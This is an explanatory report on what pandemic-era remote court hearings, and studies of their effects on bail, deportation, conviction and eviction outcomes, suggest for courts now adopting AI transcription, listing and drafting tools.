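# Lessons from Rushed Court Digitization for Deploying AI Tools in Justice Systems

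## How courts moved hearings online and which AI tools they now use

A remote hearing is one in which at least one participant takes part by video or telephone. Before 2020, courts used remote hearings for particular people and purposes. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed court buildings in spring 2020, courts in many countries moved much of their work to video and telephone within weeks, and a good part of it stayed there after the buildings reopened. Courts are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI) software that transcribes hearings, sorts cases and helps to write orders. Courts planning to introduce AI can learn from the research and complaints that followed the move to remote hearings, so far as the two changes are alike.

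### The spring of 2020

Courts already used video before the pandemic. *The Courts, the Remote Hearing and the Pandemic* (Legg and Song, 2021) traces the practice back to closed-circuit television and describes its established uses. Children, other vulnerable witnesses and witnesses who were far away gave evidence by video. Prisoners appeared from jail for bail and pre-trial hearings, and interpreters and experts also took part by video. In nearly all of these hearings, the judge sat in a courtroom and one or two people appeared on a screen. The pandemic brought hearings in which everyone took part from outside the courtroom, and almost nobody had studied these apart from a few small pilots.

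The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. By 23 March Australia and the United Kingdom had closed most court buildings and moved personal appearances online, except in jury trials already under way. Countries without the equipment took longer. On 28 April Spain passed its law allowing virtual hearings, and it held the first one in May. Legg and Song report that 56 countries had some form of remote court by mid-July.

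California let each county's trial court decide whether, when and how to hold hearings by video or telephone. The state has 58 counties, ranging from Alpine, with little more than a thousand people, to Los Angeles, with ten million. Before the pandemic, people charged with felonies (the more serious class of crime) had to come to court in person. On 27 March 2020 the governor empowered the Judicial Council, which makes the statewide court rules, to issue emergency rules. The council began issuing them on 30 March, including the rules that allowed remote hearings. Such changes ordinarily go through public and judicial scrutiny, but according to the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), the council prioritized the capacity to adapt.

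Remote hearing policies varied by court. PPIC found no sign of one in nine counties; on average, policies were in force for 180 days of 2020. Some courts made video the default, others granted it on request, and one told PPIC it had required remote appearances in some cases without ever formally adopting a policy. People in jail were the most likely to appear by video, because a court could set up one central system with the jail. Three quarters of the courts that answered PPIC's survey used video for more than half of jailed defendants' arraignments (the hearings at which a court formally presents the charges). One court had the jail first ask defendants whether they would rather come in person, while others reported holding all such arraignments by video. Most courts consulted local prosecutors, public defenders and county agencies, but the court in Orange County went ahead despite criticism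 from the county's district attorney and public defender.

In England and Wales, one national agency, HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), moved hearings online, mainly through one system, the Cloud Video Platform. Baksi, a legal journalist who reviewed the change in 2022, dates the roll-out to July 2020, about four months after court buildings closed. HMCTS already had digital plans, which the lockdowns sped up. Although courts shared a platform, the chair of a family lawyers' group told Baksi that practice varied from court to court and sometimes between judges in the same building. In July 2022 courts were still holding over 7,700 remote hearings a week, 32% of all hearings not conducted on paper. Ellen Lefley of the law reform group JUSTICE complained that the technology had come "ahead of time" and "not as a result of careful testing", so courts were making changes in the dark.

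### What outlasted the emergency

Bloomberg Law's *Virtual Court Hearings Earn Permanent Spot After Pandemic's End* (2023) lists eight US states, including Alaska, Arizona and Texas, that had permanently adopted remote hearings by May 2023. Some held most civil hearings remotely when no evidence was being presented, and others also held procedural hearings in criminal cases remotely. PPIC found that every state still permitted or required remote appearances in some criminal proceedings.

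A year into the pandemic, California's chief justice set up a working group, which found that remote technology had increased access to the courts and recommended keeping it. The legislature then passed Assembly Bill 199, which allowed remote appearances in criminal proceedings other than felony trials through 2023. The studies that supported remote hearings at the time dealt mainly with how courts ran, and their findings on efficiency came mostly from people who worked in the courts. None had looked at convictions or sentences. The one earlier study of criminal outcomes that PPIC cites, on bail hearings in Cook County, Illinois, had linked video to higher bail. PPIC analyzed convictions and sentences only after the law took effect, and found that remote hearing policies had affected both.

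The use of video is still growing in England and Wales. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) sets out the current guidance: adult defendants in custody and their advocates may ordinarily attend most preliminary hearings by video, trials ordinarily take place in person, and the judge can depart from either rule. In October 2026 the government promised £17.4 million for a pilot in at least four police force areas, where defendants will attend their first hearing by video from the police station, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026). Such hearings already happen in several places. Sir Brian Leveson, whose review of the criminal courts recommended testing them more widely, asked for an evaluation of the quality of justice as well as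 of the process. When the judges described the planned pilot in July, they mentioned operational and resourcing issues but not the effect on defendants.

### What the AI tools do

Automatic transcription software turns recorded speech into text. Many courts record their hearings and pay people to type up a recording when somebody needs it, such as for an appeal. Software can produce the text during the hearing or soon after, so a judge or clerk can search it for a name or an answer. A judge who uses the text to find the right place in a recording can still listen to the recording. But if the text becomes the official record, which the law treats as the authoritative account of the hearing, the outcome of an appeal may depend on how the software transcribed a single word.

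Court staff and judges use triage tools to sort, prioritize or flag cases between filing and hearing, when somebody has to read each case and decide whether and when it goes before a judge. In English courts, the scheduling is called "listing" and is done by specialist listing officers. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that AI could identify the cases that are ready for trial and the court centres with room to hear them, the Law Gazette reported. She thought AI might later predict, as good listing officers already try to do every day, which trials will "crack", or not go ahead, usually because the defendant pleads guilty.

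A drafting tool produces text for a judge or clerk to edit into an order or judgment. Courts use it late in a case, after the judge has heard the parties or read the papers, although the same software can also summarize a long filing at the start. Its best-known fault is fabricating content that has no basis in the recording, the file or the law, such as a citation to a case that never existed. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that nearly all of the 13 American judges whom researchers interviewed raised invented cases or related worries. Several said they treated the software like an intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew.

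Actual products straddle these categories. A dictation program that takes down a judge's spoken order is transcription software doing part of a drafting job.

### Who uses them now

Most official projects are at the pilot stage. Ireland's Courts Service, for example, has tested a €170,000 transcription system, the DAR AI Assistant, on recordings from around the country and is now moving it into a small live pilot, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). Only judges and staff will use it, mainly to find passages in long sittings without playing back the whole recording. The Courts Service does not intend it to replace outside transcribers and will tell users to check the text against the audio before relying on it.

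India is piloting two tools for judges. One helps with legal research, and the other, Digital Courts 2.1, is a case management system that also transcribes and translates a judge's dictation of orders and judgments. On 31 July 2026, the law minister told parliament that both were still in testing and that the government had set aside 53.57 crore rupees (about 536 million) for such new court technology, according to IANS's *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026).

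England has the widest range of projects. In *Court Modernisation* (2026), a statement to the UK Parliament, the Ministry of Justice announced pilots of a listing tool at Preston and Isleworth in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. The government's press release *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* (2026) announced a trial of transcription for judges in the immigration and asylum tribunals, and plans to develop AI assistants for research and case analysis in the Crown Court. A further announcement, *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, covers a study led by HMCTS of whether AI could give victims cheaper and faster transcripts.

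The latest US figures come from the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey of 116 judges and court professionals in state, county and municipal courts, carried out with the National Center for State Courts. Just over 10% said their court had integrated AI tools into its work, another 17% said it planned to within a year, and more than 70% reported neither. But an overwhelming majority of respondents already used AI in their own work, mostly public products such as ChatGPT. They used it most often to draft and edit documents, followed by legal research, and only 2% used it for scheduling. One judge who had lost a clerk for lack of funding was using several tools to transcribe hearings and to compare material with case law and statutes. Only 39% said their court offered any AI training.

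These percentages are shares of individual respondents rather than courts, and 116 people is a small sample for fifty state court systems. The publisher also belongs to a company that sells AI products to lawyers. A year earlier, Thomson Reuters (2025) reported that 17% of respondents said their court was using generative AI, the kind that writes text, but that survey question was different, so the two figures do not show a decline. Even with these limitations, the gap between what courts have adopted and what their staff already do is wide, and a court that has not adopted AI may well have orders that were written or edited with a chatbot.

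### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Backlogs helped drive both the move to online hearings and the adoption of AI tools. By December 2020, California had about 55,000 unresolved criminal cases that would ordinarily have finished within six months, and video offered a way to keep cases moving while people stayed at home. The British government presents its AI projects as part of the answer to a criminal court backlog that was at a record high in October 2026. Baroness Carr attributes most of that backlog to years of underinvestment, which a listing tool will not fix. In the United States, caseloads remain below their pre-pandemic level, and the strain comes more from staffing. In the 2026 survey, 59% of respondents reported staff shortages in the past year.

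Adopting tools before evaluating them is a weaker parallel between the two periods, at least for official projects. The Irish system was tested before its pilot, and the British government promises "highly controlled environments" for its Crown Court assistants before judges see them. Neither step had much of a counterpart in the spring of 2020. However, the courts minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament in March 2026 that HMCTS was working to expand AI transcription and that her department had published no estimate of the time it would save (Parallel Parliament, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, 2026). Some staff also draft with public chatbots without waiting for any evaluation.

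Remote hearings and AI tools are most alike in who judges their success. Court workers supplied most of the early evidence that remote hearings were efficient, and they are now supplying the evidence on AI. Respondents to the 2026 survey forecast that AI would save them three hours a week this year and more than nine within five years. The survey included no litigants or defendants, so its results can't be used to judge whether faster orders were also correct.

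The emergency, however, is over. In March 2020 a court that refused video might have held no hearings at all, whereas a court that turns down an AI tool in 2026 can keep working with its typists and listing officers, though its delays will continue. Those delays do harm, but the harm is familiar and there is time to test the tool. California's reason for skipping public scrutiny of its rules no longer applies.

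AI also affects the content of transcripts and orders, which video left alone. Walsh, writing in 2020 about the risks of both technologies, argued that remote hearings involve "only a different way of transmitting evidence and representations", while the analysis stays with the judge. He was contrasting video with AI that resolves disputes, which none of these courts proposes. Baroness Carr describes the present tools as "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", but their tasks include producing the transcript that an appeal court may read and the first wording of an order. Convictions and sentences in California shifted even though video changed only how hearings were transmitted, which is a poor basis for assuming that a tool that alters the content will leave them unchanged.

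Mistakes in content are also harder to notice than a failed video link. Everyone in the hearing knows when the link fails, and the judge can stop, as England's then Lord Chief Justice told MPs he had recently had to do in the Court of Appeal. But if software drops the word "not" from a witness's answer, the hearing carries on, and the person affected may have no lawyer to check for the error.

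## What video hearings did to bail, deportation and conviction rates

Before 2020, researchers had compared video and in-person hearings in two large sets of American court records. Both involved people in custody, and in both, those who appeared by video did worse. The pandemic then extended video hearings to many other people, and the results became mixed. In California, fewer arrests led to a conviction while courts had remote hearing policies. In Arkansas, traffic courts dismissed fewer charges in video hearings. In Philadelphia, a long trip to court made tenants more likely to lose their cases by not showing up, which suggests that video could help them. None of these studies assigned hearings at random, as a trial in Utah did, so each depends on how well the researchers ruled out other explanations.

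### Higher bail in Chicago

Bail lets a defendant stay out of jail until trial, usually in return for a bond, a sum of money he loses if he fails to return to court. In 1999 Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, began to hold most of the city's felony bail hearings over closed-circuit television. The defendant stayed in a basement room near the holding pens while the judge and the lawyers sat in the courtroom. The county expected to cut costs without harming defendants. *Efficiency and Cost* (Diamond, Bowman and colleagues, 2010) reports that nobody studied whether it would, either before the change or in its early period.

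Their own study used the court clerk's records of 645,117 felony bond decisions from 1991 through 2007, which they obtained by subpoena in a lawsuit. They averaged the bonds for each month, adjusted for inflation and fitted a trend to the months before televised hearings began on 1 June 1999. They then compared later bonds with the continuation of that trend, a method called interrupted time series. Bonds rose immediately by about $21,000, or 51%. They also rose for each of the six crimes the researchers examined separately, from 58% for armed robbery to 90% for residential burglary. The increase lasted. Bonds had been falling by about 0.66% a month before the change, and afterwards they barely moved.

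Homicide and serious sexual assault cases kept their live hearings, so they served as a comparison group. Their average bond rose by 13%, but the study's margin of error runs from a 5% fall to a 31% rise, so the increase could be due to chance. Even a 31% rise is well below the 51% rise in televised cases, which suggests that television, or something that arrived with it, raised bonds. But the comparison cases made up less than 3% of the total, and their bonds were already more than ten times as high as the rest. Judges may well set bail differently in such serious cases.

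The effect of video is harder to separate from the other conditions of the hearings. In the last months of 1998, the county had moved bail hearings from branch courts around Chicago to one central courtroom. Public defenders in the branch courts had handled a dozen or more bail cases a day, while the central courtroom heard 100 to 150, at about thirty seconds each. Bonds jumped when video began, several months after the move, so the move alone is a poor explanation. But it did shape the video hearings. The defense lawyer had never met the client and read out a few facts that an investigator had collected at the holding pen. The monitors were black and white, and their contrast was so poor that dark-skinned defendants were hard to see. A defendant who watched the judge on his own monitor was looking away from the camera, so he could seem to be avoiding the judge's eyes.

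Diamond and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these features raised the bonds, but they cite an experiment in which Colbert, Paternoster and Bushway randomly assigned lawyers to some defendants attending bail reviews by video. The defendants with lawyers were more likely to have their bail reduced or to be released on a promise to return. So part of the harm in Chicago may have come from cutting defendants off from their lawyers, which better monitors would not fix.

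Locke Bowman, who co-wrote the study, had also brought the lawsuit against the county. That is a reason to look closely at the analysis, though the jump is large and appears in every crime tested. On 11 December 2008 the team gave its preliminary results to the lawyers on all sides. Four days later the case ended as moot because the county had gone back to live hearings. The television system had run for more than nine years, and the evidence had been on the clerk's computers for almost all of that time.

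### More deportations without harsher judges

One explanation for the Chicago result is that judges are harsher toward people they see on a screen. Critics of video in the US immigration courts worried about the same thing. An earlier study by Frank and Edward Walsh had found that people heard in person were nearly twice as likely to win asylum as people heard by video, but it was unclear how cases had come to be heard by video. Officials answered that video was functionally equivalent to a courtroom and did not change decisions.

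*Remote Adjudication in Immigration* (Eagly, 2015) compared video and in-person deportation cases using government records that code each hearing as one or the other. The national sample covered 153,835 cases decided in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, all involving adults who stayed in detention throughout. About a quarter were heard by video. Judges ordered 83% of the video group deported, against 80% of the in-person group. In eight court locations that used both methods heavily, the gap was wider, at 88% against 83%.

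The judges' rulings do not explain the gap. In a deportation case, the judge first decides whether the government has proper grounds for removal, and for detained people the answer is nearly always yes. To avoid deportation, the person must then ask either for "relief", such as asylum, which allows them to stay, or for voluntary departure, which means leaving without some of the penalties of a deportation order. Judges granted relief to 40% of those who asked for it in both groups, but only 7% of people on video asked, compared with 10% of those in the courtroom.

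Roughly, of 1,000 detained people heard in person, about 100 would ask for relief and 40 would get it. Of 1,000 heard by video, about 70 would ask and 28 would get it. Twelve fewer people would win the right to stay, even though judges granted the same share of requests in both groups. The rest of the gap in deportation rates comes from fewer voluntary departures and from judges terminating fewer cases at the first stage.

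Eagly calls this disengagement, meaning that people on video took less part in their own cases. They were also less likely to have a lawyer (15%, compared with 18% of people heard in person). In the eight heavy-use locations, after she adjusted for nationality, type of charge, judge and other factors, people heard in person were 90% more likely to apply for relief and 35% more likely to obtain a lawyer. When judges postponed a case to allow time to look for a lawyer, 36% of the in-person group found one, compared with 29% of the video group.

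To look for explanations of this effect, Eagly visited courts and detention centers in six busy locations and interviewed people who worked there. A representative of the immigration judges' association thought detainees saw the judge as "a big, disembodied head on the television" and did not always understand that they were in court. Eagly suggests that some people gave up on a process that looked illegitimate to them. She also points to the difficulty of presenting a case by video, poorer contact with lawyers and others in the courtroom, and the absence of family or other members of the public.

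These explanations rest on interviews and observation, and the statistics can't show which is right. The comparison has some protection against bias because a case usually went on video because of the detention center's location and the courtroom's equipment, before anyone had looked at its merits. But a detention center far from the court may also be far from lawyers, in which case some detainees would have lacked a lawyer even without video. Eagly's adjustment for the judge helps control for differences between courts, but does less to control for differences between detention centers that share a judge.

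The equal grant rate could still hide some harshness. If video discouraged mainly people with weak claims, the remaining claims would be stronger on average, and judges should have granted more of them. In the eight locations, judges granted relief less often by video (39%) than in person (44%), although the difference was no longer statistically significant after Eagly's adjustments. Her data give no good evidence of harsher judging, but they don't rule it out.

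Video seemed to be going well if judged only by the courts' own measures. Cases took 17 days on average instead of 29, and fewer of them needed a trial. People appealed 3.3% of deportation orders made by video, compared with 4.3% of those made in person. Requests for an in-person hearing also fell, from 1,227 in 2010 to 289 in 2012, but several lawyers told Eagly that they had never asked or had stopped after a judge refused.

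### Fewer convictions in California

California's county courts set their own remote hearing policies in 2020 and dropped and readopted them at different times, so PPIC could compare arrests made with and without a policy in force. About half of the 801,521 adult arrests in its cleaned 2020 data took place in a county that had a policy in force that day. PPIC measured whether each arrest led to a conviction within 180 days.

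The result is an intention-to-treat estimate, meaning the effect of being covered by a remote-hearing policy, whether or not the individual hearing was remote. PPIC had to use this kind of estimate because the state's records do not show which hearings were remote. *Pandemic Policymaking and Changed Outcomes in Criminal Courts* (Harris 2023), the study's technical account, describes how two researchers worked out when each policy applied by reading thousands of court orders, press releases and web pages, some of them deleted and recovered from archives. They counted a county as having a policy even if it covered only some types of hearing. Many arrests under a policy led to in-person hearings, and arrests not under one led to remote hearings, so the estimate probably understates the effect of a remote hearing.

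The analysis adjusts for the alleged crime, the person's record, the county and the month. It is closely related to difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. Arrests made under a remote hearing policy were 1.5 percentage points less likely to lead to a conviction within 180 days. About 13% of arrests in 2020 led to a conviction that quickly, so this is a fall of roughly a tenth. The effect was almost the same for felonies and misdemeanors, the less serious crimes.

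Among people convicted of misdemeanors, the share sentenced to jail also fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the shares given probation and money penalties each rose by 1 point. For felonies, prison sentences fell by 1.5 points and jail sentences, which are shorter, rose by 1.6, but both changes are only borderline statistically significant. The clearest felony change was among Black defendants, whose prison sentences fell from 26.6% to 22.8% of convictions while jail sentences rose from 66.6% to 70.6%.

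Some of the drop in convictions could reflect delay rather than leniency, because a defendant convicted after the 180-day limit, say on day 200, counts as not convicted. The sentencing figures cover only people convicted within the limit, so if remote hearings changed which cases finished quickly, the mix of sentences would change even if judges sentenced every case as before.

Local outbreaks are another difficulty. The adjustments account for lasting differences between counties and for statewide waves of infection, but not for an outbreak in one county that both prolonged its remote hearings and slowed its courts. PPIC considers such a hidden cause unlikely because it would have to follow the same irregular pattern as the policies. But presiding judges often cited local infection rates when they adopted or extended a policy, so outbreaks could well follow that pattern. The finding that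 outcomes differed under these policies is solid, but it is less certain that the remote hearings themselves caused the difference.

PPIC could not establish how remote hearings may have affected convictions. It notes that more than 97% of California's criminal cases end in a plea bargain, and that for most defendants the arraignment is the only court appearance that shapes the result. Any effect on convictions therefore probably came mostly through bargaining between lawyers, not trials.

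### A racial gap that widened

PPIC reports that remote hearing policies narrowed the difference in conviction rates between Black and white defendants. Its own adjusted rates show the opposite.

| Share of arrests leading to conviction within 180 days | No remote policy | Remote policy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.8% | 12.4% | −1.4 |
| Black | 13.3% | 11.2% | −2.1 |
| Latino | 14.6% | 13.3% | −1.3 |

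The Black rate was 0.5 points below the white rate without a policy and 1.2 points below with one. For misdemeanors alone, the gap went from 0.1 points to 1.0. The gap between Latino and white defendants hardly changed on these figures (from 0.8 to 0.9 points), though PPIC describes it as narrowing too.

The error seems to come from misreading a minus sign. In a second analysis, PPIC estimated how much of the raw gap between two groups each factor explained. Latino people were 1.6 points more likely than white people to be convicted in 2020, and the remote hearing term was −0.11, so it made that gap smaller. Black people were 1.6 points less likely than white people to be convicted, and the term was −0.09. PPIC reads this as a narrowing too, but adding a negative number to a negative gap makes the gap bigger. The main report also says that Black people became more likely than white people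 to be convicted under the policies, which contradicts the 11.2% and 12.4% in its own text.

The two analyses also measure different things, which is why they disagree about Latino defendants. The second mostly reflects that more of the arrests of Latino people happened in places and months with a remote policy. The rates in the table compare people of the same group with and without a policy, which is closer to what a legislator would want to know.

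Black defendants' conviction rate fell the most under remote hearings, so these findings don't mean that they did worse. But California was deciding whether to keep remote hearings, and a reader of the summary would have thought the hearings were narrowing racial differences in conviction rates when they were widening them.

### Dismissed charges and missed eviction hearings

Traffic court is a simpler setting. *Judging at a Distance* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2026) examined all the cases from three courthouses in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2020 and found that courts were less likely to dismiss charges when the hearing took place by video. A difference-in-differences comparison found that this disadvantage shrank when everyone used the same technology, which suggests that at least part of the problem is inequality between litigants, such as differences in connection quality or familiarity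 with the software. The abstract gives the direction of both effects but not their size, and the journal published a corrigendum to the article in April 2026, so it would be unwise to treat the result as being as firm as California's 1.5 points.

Hemrajani and Hobert also report that, in traffic cases from the same county in 2019 and 2020, courts were less likely to dismiss charges at arraignments held near the end of a court session. They examine this pattern as a possible sign of judges' fatigue, but courts might also leave certain kinds of case until last. Either way, the result of a hearing was associated with its scheduling, which can seem purely administrative.

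Tenants who missed their 8:45 a.m. hearing in Philadelphia's eviction court got a default judgment, which is entered against a party who does not respond or appear. Nearly 40% of tenants facing eviction between 2005 and 2021 lost this way. *Longer trips to court cause evictions* (Hoffman and Strezhnev, 2023) estimated each tenant's journey to the courthouse by public transport and compared it with the case's outcome. An extra hour of travel raised the chance of default by 3.8 to 8.6 percentage points, depending on the method.

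People who live far from a courthouse differ in other ways from people who live near it, so the researchers compared tenants in similar neighborhoods, tenants at the same straight-line distance from the court, and tenants of the same landlord in different parts of the city. They also controlled for weekend travel time, when the court holds no hearings, to separate the weekday journey from the general quality of local transport. The effect held in every comparison. It also appeared in the Texas county that includes Houston, where tenants of a single building sometimes had to go to different courthouses, and those assigned to the farther one defaulted more. The researchers estimate that Philadelphia would have had between 4,125 and 9,246 fewer defaults if nobody had needed more than ten minutes to reach the court.

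The evidence that remote hearings remove the effect of travel time on defaults is much weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. During the pandemic, tenants could ask to appear by telephone or video, and the link between travel time and default disappeared. But this part of the study had only 2,895 tenants, compared with 232,709 in the main analysis, so it could easily have missed a real effect. A moratorium on evictions had also changed which cases reached the court. Only about 7% of filings included a request for a remote hearing, so the option can hardly explain why distance stopped mattering for everyone else. About 47% of hearings in the emergency period still ended in default, a higher rate than in the years just before it.

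Travel time made no detectable difference to public housing tenants either, even though they had no video hearings, which suggests that other measures might also work. Their hearings started half an hour later, the housing authority had usually been in touch with them for some time, and according to tenants' lawyers nobody enforced the starting time very strictly. Hoffman and Strezhnev recommend remote hearings, but also easier rescheduling and letting tenants reopen a default without an excuse. Their data support the last two changes at least as well as remote hearings.

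Tenants who avoid a default can still lose their homes. Tenants won fewer than 2% of judgments, and those who came to court and settled were only slightly less likely to be locked out than those who defaulted, and were locked out slightly later. Tenants who appear do gain the chance that the landlord drops the case and, in more recent years, access to free advice at the courthouse. As in immigration court, the protections can help only people who take part.

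### Why the findings conflict

What video replaced explains much of the disagreement. Guards bring a detained immigrant to the courtroom, so video does not save him bus fare or a day off work. It saves the government the trip but gives him little, and it takes away his chance to talk quietly with a lawyer or see his family in the room. A tenant with an hour's journey and an 8:45 deadline may get no hearing at all without video, so she can gain from a remote hearing even if it is worse than one in person.

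Whether people could choose a remote hearing also matters. Tenants in Philadelphia could request one, but detainees in immigration court almost never had a say. Over six years, judges moved an average of only 102 hearings a year from video to the courtroom. California had both arrangements, and its data combine jailed defendants with those not in custody, so an average across all of them could hide harm to one group and benefit to another.

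In 2020 the alternative to a remote hearing was also changing from month to month. In Chicago, hearings by television had replaced hearings in a working courtroom. But many California courts had closed or cut back their courtrooms, so a county without a remote policy might have been holding few hearings of any kind. The 1.5-point drop therefore comes from comparing remote hearings with pandemic-era courts, so it is a poor guide to what happens when remote hearings replace normal ones.

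The studies also measure different outcomes. A judge sets a bond amount in a single decision, while a deportation order depends on a series of steps, starting with whether the person applied for relief. Default rates measure attendance, and the rate of conviction within 180 days reflects both guilty pleas and how quickly cases are resolved. Video could bring more tenants to court but make them less persuasive there, and a study of defaults would show only the improved attendance. It also isn't always clear which outcome is better. As PPIC points out, someone convicted of a misdemeanor might prefer a few months in jail to two years of probation, although a shift from jail to probation looks more lenient in the data.

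The evidence is most worrying for people in custody who had no choice about appearing by video and were apart from their lawyers. It is most encouraging for people whose main difficulty was getting to court, though that benefit is still inferred more from the cost of travel than from good measurements. These results should therefore not be added up to decide whether video is good or bad for litigants overall.

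### Where a court should look when it adds AI

Cook County and the immigration courts both introduced video to handle cases and did not regard it as a change in how judges decide them. In Cook County, nobody checked whether video affected bonds. Immigration court officials defended video by pointing to judges' decisions, and Eagly's figures largely support them on that narrow question. But the harm was in the applications that people never made, which comparing rulings could not reveal.

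AI tools for courts are described in a similar way. A listing tool, for instance, only decides when a case is heard, but if it fills gaps in the calendar by bringing hearings forward, defendants have less time to find a lawyer. If it regularly puts one kind of case at the end of the day, the Arkansas results on timing become relevant. A judge might still rule exactly as before, so the court would have to track how many defendants have lawyers, along with applications, adjournments and missed hearings, to notice any change.

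Quicker cases and fewer appeals would not be enough to show that a tool works well. A court would hope for both from a good tool, but Eagly also found them among people who had stopped taking part. A self-represented litigant may not challenge a mistake in an official-looking transcript, so the court may record fewer complaints even when transcripts are wrong.

To find such effects, a court has to know which cases involved the tool. Eagly could study video because the immigration courts recorded the form of each hearing. California did not, so PPIC had to reconstruct the policies from old web pages and could produce only a diluted estimate. Courts using AI could easily leave the same gap in their records, because a draft order looks the same whether a clerk or a program wrote the first version. Recording the use of AI in the case file takes little effort at the time and may be impossible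 later.

The eviction and deportation studies also suggest that a single tool may help some people and hurt others, depending on what they would have had without it. For example, HMCTS is studying AI transcripts for victims in England. A transcript with some errors may be a clear gain for a victim who could never have paid for one, but an appellant who would otherwise have had a careful human transcript could be worse off. The court would learn very little about either group from an average over the two.

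## Who had trouble taking part in remote hearings

A person can join a remote hearing but be unable to take part because they cannot hear the judge, reach their lawyer or follow what is going on. Most people surveyed after remote hearings in England and Wales and in Indiana managed well enough, and many of those without lawyers wanted their next hearing to be remote too. Those who had the most trouble were people who needed support or an interpreter, or whose lawyer was somewhere else. But the surveys included almost nobody who had failed to get through to the court at all.

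### Four surveys that counted different things

The earliest figures come from a review of civil hearings in England and Wales, *The impact of COVID-19 measures on the civil justice system* (Byrom, Beardon and Kendrick, 2020). The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, commissioned the review, which was carried out from 1 to 15 May 2020. Its online survey drew 1,077 responses about hearings held since 19 March (Heath, *Impact of COVID-19 measures on civil courts report published*). Most respondents were lawyers. 1COR QMLR's *Civil Justice Council Report on the Impact of COVID-19* (2020) notes that the short timetable limited the response from lay people, and Byrom, Beardon and Kendrick warned against generalizing from their findings.

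The official evaluation, Clark's (2021) *Evaluation of remote hearings during the COVID 19 pandemic*, followed in December 2021. It draws on 8,328 survey responses and 180 interviews collected for HMCTS. HMCTS (2020) opened a web page for the evaluation in November 2020 and added the report a year later, so the report is easy to misdate. Members of the public answered between January and March 2021, about hearings held from May to October 2020. Judges, lawyers and court staff answered in May and June 2021, about their experience since March 2020. The public's answers therefore describe an early version of a service that HMCTS later improved.

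*Virtual Justice* (Benninger, Colwell and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford study of US criminal courts, surveyed 240 defense lawyers in late summer 2020 and interviewed judges, lawyers and court staff in three places. The survey sample was not representative, even of the lawyers' association it came from. *Accessing Justice with Zoom* (Quintanilla, Hugenberg and colleagues, 2023) surveyed civil litigants in Indiana shortly after their hearings. Of the 2,428 completed surveys, the analysis covers only the 1,878 usable responses from people without lawyers, 563 of whom had attended remotely.

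| Study | Who answered | When the hearings took place | Technical trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrom and colleagues | 1,077 people, mostly lawyers | March–May 2020 | In 44.7% of hearings |
| Clark | 3,334 members of the public heard remotely | May–October 2020 | For 19% of people |
| Benninger and colleagues | 240 defense lawyers | Up to late summer 2020 | 78.3% of lawyers had met poor sound |
| Quintanilla and colleagues | 563 people without lawyers heard remotely | May–December 2022 | For 9% of people |

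Much of the difference between these rates comes from what each survey counted. A hearing has several participants, and it counts as having a problem if any one of them does. If each of three people had a 19% chance of a problem, independently of the others, 47% of hearings would have at least one person with a problem. So the rapid review's 44.7% and the official 19% could both be right. The Stanford figure is higher because it counts lawyers who had ever encountered the problem.

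Judges reported more trouble than anyone else. In the HMCTS survey, 26% of judges said that more than half of their remote hearings had technical problems, compared with 10% of lawyers. This may be partly because a judge has to deal with every participant's bad connection. But judges, lawyers and staff chose whether to answer the survey, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

### Devices, connections and help

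In the HMCTS survey, 61% of people joined on a mobile phone and only 21% on a laptop, and about two thirds used audio only. Video users had technical problems twice as often as audio users (30% against 15%). The most common problems were intermittent sound, lost connections and poor sound quality. Only 2% of the public reported an adjournment because of technology, so most hearings with a fault carried on.

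Nearly half (48%) of those who joined from a court building or police custody had trouble, compared with 37% of those who joined by video on a mobile phone at home. People in custody could not choose their equipment or go elsewhere for a better signal.

Benninger and colleagues asked defense lawyers how often their clients had the devices, internet access and private space needed for remote hearings. Two thirds of the lawyers thought that clients out of custody had a smartphone all or most of the time. About half thought the same of internet access, 56% of a private space, and 35% of a tablet or computer. These figures are based on lawyers' impressions and show the share of lawyers who gave each answer, not the share of defendants who had access. The lawyers thought that clients in custody had even less access.

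Technical support was also uneven. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains the family courts, reported that 30.4% of respondents to the rapid review said nobody had provided it. In the later HMCTS survey, 80% of remote users remembered receiving instructions, but only 22% remembered being given someone to contact if the technology failed during the hearing. More than half had no chance to test their connection beforehand. People who had technical trouble were less likely to have received instructions than those who had none (76% against 90%). The instructions may have prevented problems, or well-organized courts may have both sent instructions and run smoother hearings.

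When someone dropped out of a large call, the court did not always notice, and the clerk did not always have a way to reach them. People who rejoined were not always told what they had missed. One lawyer described a telephone hearing that went ahead without a lawyer the court had failed to dial in, and a later decision overturned the result. Another said a client had been unable to hear the lawyer for the whole hearing.

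### Talking to a lawyer in private

Lawyers and clients in a courtroom can whisper or pass notes, but in remote hearings they were rarely in the same place. Among people with a lawyer, 46% of those who attended remotely found it easy to communicate with their lawyer, compared with 57% of those who attended in person. Some used WhatsApp on a second device, which wasn't possible for people whose only phone was in use for the hearing. One Crown Court defendant, who could see his barrister but had no way to talk to him, said "I was a spectator really".

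Communicating with a lawyer was harder for remote users whom the evaluation classed as vulnerable because of debt, drug or alcohol problems, domestic abuse, unstable housing or a limiting health condition. Clark reports in the text that 41% of vulnerable remote users disagreed that this communication was easy, against 29% of others, but gives 49% and 35% in a table. The table is more likely to be right, because it also gives a rate of 40% for all represented remote users, which would fit the figures in the text only if nearly all of those users were vulnerable. The gap is at least 12 points in either version.

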